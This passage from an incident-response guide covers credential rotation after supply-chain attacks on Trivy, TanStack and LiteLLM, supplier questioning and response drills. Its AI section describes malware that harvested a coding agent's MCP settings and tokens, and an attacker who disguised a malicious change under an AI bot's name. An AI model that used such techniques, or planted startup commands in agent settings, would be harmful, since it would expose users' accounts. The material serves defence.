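The publishing token comes first only because some malware spreads by itself, which is why Socket and Marinho both put npm tokens at the top. If the malware only steals credentials, the cloud role should come first. The model keys come last, but a thief can start spending with them immediately, so if the assistant can stop for an hour, the company should disable those keys at the start and issue new ones later.

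For the cloud role, an administrator also has to block temporary credentials issued before the clean-up, because any that the malware has already copied may work until they expire.

After each revocation, somebody should try the old credential from a clean machine to check that the service rejects it. The company also needs to look for access the intruder created, such as new keys, accounts or connected apps, because these keep working after the old credentials are replaced. In the Salesloft break-in, for example, the attacker added a guest user.

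The search for misuse covers the time from the first possible infection until the last exposed credential is revoked. Cloud logs can show sign-ins from unfamiliar addresses and new accounts. If the malware planted in Trivy couldn't reach its own server, it tried to put the stolen data in a public repository called `tpcp-docs` on the victim's GitHub account. Such a repository is strong evidence of theft, but theft may have occurred without one because the malware used this method only as a fallback.

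### Trivy's incomplete rotation

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub pipeline at Trivy and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Aqua Security later found that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers still had working credentials.

Eighteen days later, on 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish the malicious version of Trivy and redirect nearly all the version tags of its GitHub add-on to malware. The malware ran before the real scan, which then finished normally, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua contained the attack in about three hours, but on 22 March the attackers returned, published more malicious images and made internal repositories public. The second clean-up had evidently left them a way in as well.

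By then the malicious scanner had run in other projects' pipelines, including LiteLLM's, where it stole the token that attackers used to publish the malicious releases of 24 March. Because Aqua's staff missed a credential on 1 March, malware spread through two suppliers to the machines of people who may never have used Trivy.

Aqua hasn't said which credential it missed. Robert, a French technical blogger, reports BoostSecurity's view that it was probably the token of a service account called aqua-bot, which at least 33 of the organisation's pipelines used. The attackers used aqua-bot on 19 March, which is consistent with this inference but doesn't confirm it.

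The advisory text in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* gives another possible explanation. The team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and the rotation took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets. A complete list of credentials would have prevented the first mistake, but to prevent the second, the team would have had to cut off all access before issuing replacements.

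Trivy's maintainers eventually reset all credentials. In the project's closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised to users and confirmed that no previously issued credential was still valid.

### The TanStack compromise and OpenAI's response

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker first proposed a change to the source code. A pipeline automatically built the proposed code, which let the attacker plant malware in a cache shared with the release pipeline. When the release pipeline next ran, it restored the cache, and the malware read a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory.

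An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after it started. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases. It couldn't withdraw most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them, so they stayed available until npm's staff removed them. TanStack thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

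The malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, says the attacker got into some of the internal code repositories these employees could open and took "limited credential material". OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended login sessions, replaced all credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It reported no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or changed its software.

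The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them but planned to leave the old Mac certificate valid until 12 June, a month after the announcement, because revoking it sooner could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine apps. Until then, OpenAI arranged for Apple's approval process to reject new software signed with the old certificate. Macs block unapproved apps by default, though users can override the warning. The delay is a reasonable exception to the rule of revoking old credentials immediately, because OpenAI had another way to limit misuse and set a revocation date.

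OpenAI had begun adding a dependency cooldown to employees' computers, but these two devices didn't have it yet. The company says the cooldown would have prevented the download.

In its statement, OpenAI doesn't name the forensic firm it hired or publish the firm's findings. It also doesn't say when it discovered the infection, how many repositories the attacker entered, or whether the stolen material included the signing certificates. Its finding of no misuse covers at most two days.

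Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was just as confident after the same attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company believed on 11 May that it had rotated every affected credential, but it had missed one. Three days later an attacker used that credential to copy all of Grafana's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

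Grafana suspended all its GitHub apps, including those with no sign of compromise, within about three and a half hours of confirming the theft on 16 May. This cut off access before staff had worked out which credentials the attacker had, but it also interrupted legitimate automated work. Replacing or suspending every credential that might have been exposed took almost 30 hours. Grafana named its outside investigator, Mandiant, and reported no evidence of tampering with code delivered to users. That makes its account easier to trust than OpenAI's, although it describes a worse outcome. Grafana missed a credential, and nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that OpenAI did too.

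### Warning signs in AI systems

Stolen cloud credentials may first show up as unexpected model usage. A thief has to find out which models the account can use, so the cloud logs may show requests to list models or enable new ones. Calls to models the company never uses, or from regions where it has no servers, are also suspicious. The bill may not arrive for weeks, so an alert on daily spending is more useful.

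A company with a gateway can also compare the gateway's usage records with each provider's. If the provider charges for many more calls than the gateway recorded, someone may be using the key directly. Faulty cost tracking can cause the same difference, so the difference warrants investigation but doesn't prove theft.

Coding agents need separate checks. According to Infinum, Mini Shai-Hulud looked for Claude Code's settings, including the file that lists its MCP servers. This file can contain tokens for connected accounts, so the company should replace those tokens too. It should also check each agent's settings for startup commands that nobody remembers adding.

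Unexpected activity from a familiar bot also deserves attention. The Grafana attacker used a software delivery bot's account, and the TanStack attacker labelled a malicious change with the name "claude", though Anthropic's model was not involved. In a company where agents make hundreds of changes a day, a reviewer could easily overlook a malicious one.

### What to ask a supplier and what to keep

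A supplier's statement about an incident describes the supplier's systems. Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that a company using an AI system still has to document what the incident meant for its own systems. Sharma adds that not every such attack counts as a serious incident under the AI Act.

The most useful questions ask for facts that the customer can check or act on:

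- Which versions, file hashes and distribution channels were affected, and between what times in UTC?
- How did the intruder get in, and has the supplier confirmed this or only inferred it?
- Which credentials could the intruder read, including any of ours, and when did each one stop working?
- How far back do the logs go, and do they cover every system the intruder could have reached?
- Who outside the company checked the findings, and may we see a summary?

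The question about logs matters because "no evidence of access" can mean that the supplier checked complete records and found nothing, or that it had few records to check. A supplier may refuse to answer some questions during a police investigation, and a small open-source project may not have the staff to answer them. The customer then has to decide whether to replace its credentials without those answers. Replacing them usually causes less trouble than waiting.

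Early answers can also be wrong or inconsistent. Robert points out that Aqua took 13 days after the March attack to publish useful detail. Even then, it gave two different reasons why one version of the add-on had escaped. In one passage, Aqua credits a GitHub feature that makes releases unchangeable, but in another it says the attackers left that version alone because of how their method worked, and warns against relying on the feature. A customer who read only the first passage might trust a protection that doesn't work.

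The company should save a dated copy of each supplier statement, because suppliers often edit them. It should also keep the technical evidence, a list of the machines it checked, and the time it revoked each credential. If the company has legal reporting duties, it also needs to record when it learned of the incident.

### Rehearsing the first hour

A company can test its preparation with a timed drill. One person picks a component, a version and a period, such as the LiteLLM gateway between 11:46 and 14:20 on 21 October. The others must name every system that ran that version during that period, every key the component could read, and someone who can revoke each key.

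For the gateway, a team fails if it names only the four provider keys and misses the credentials for the gateway itself. A correct answer also includes any laptop or test server with the same image.

To check whether the search is thorough, the organiser can first put a harmless package in a few awkward places, such as a build cache, an old container image and the laptop of someone on holiday. The team should also revoke one unimportant credential, confirm that it no longer works and note what breaks. In Infinum's response to a real incident, scanning laptops through the device management system worked so well that the company added it to its written procedure.

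In October, the first known tests of stolen cloud credentials came just over three hours after LiteLLM learned of the malicious release. A team that needs a day to list its keys would have been too late. If a rehearsal takes that long, the team can use the delays to find which parts of its inventory need work, such as a token with no owner or a server that only one person knows how to log in to.
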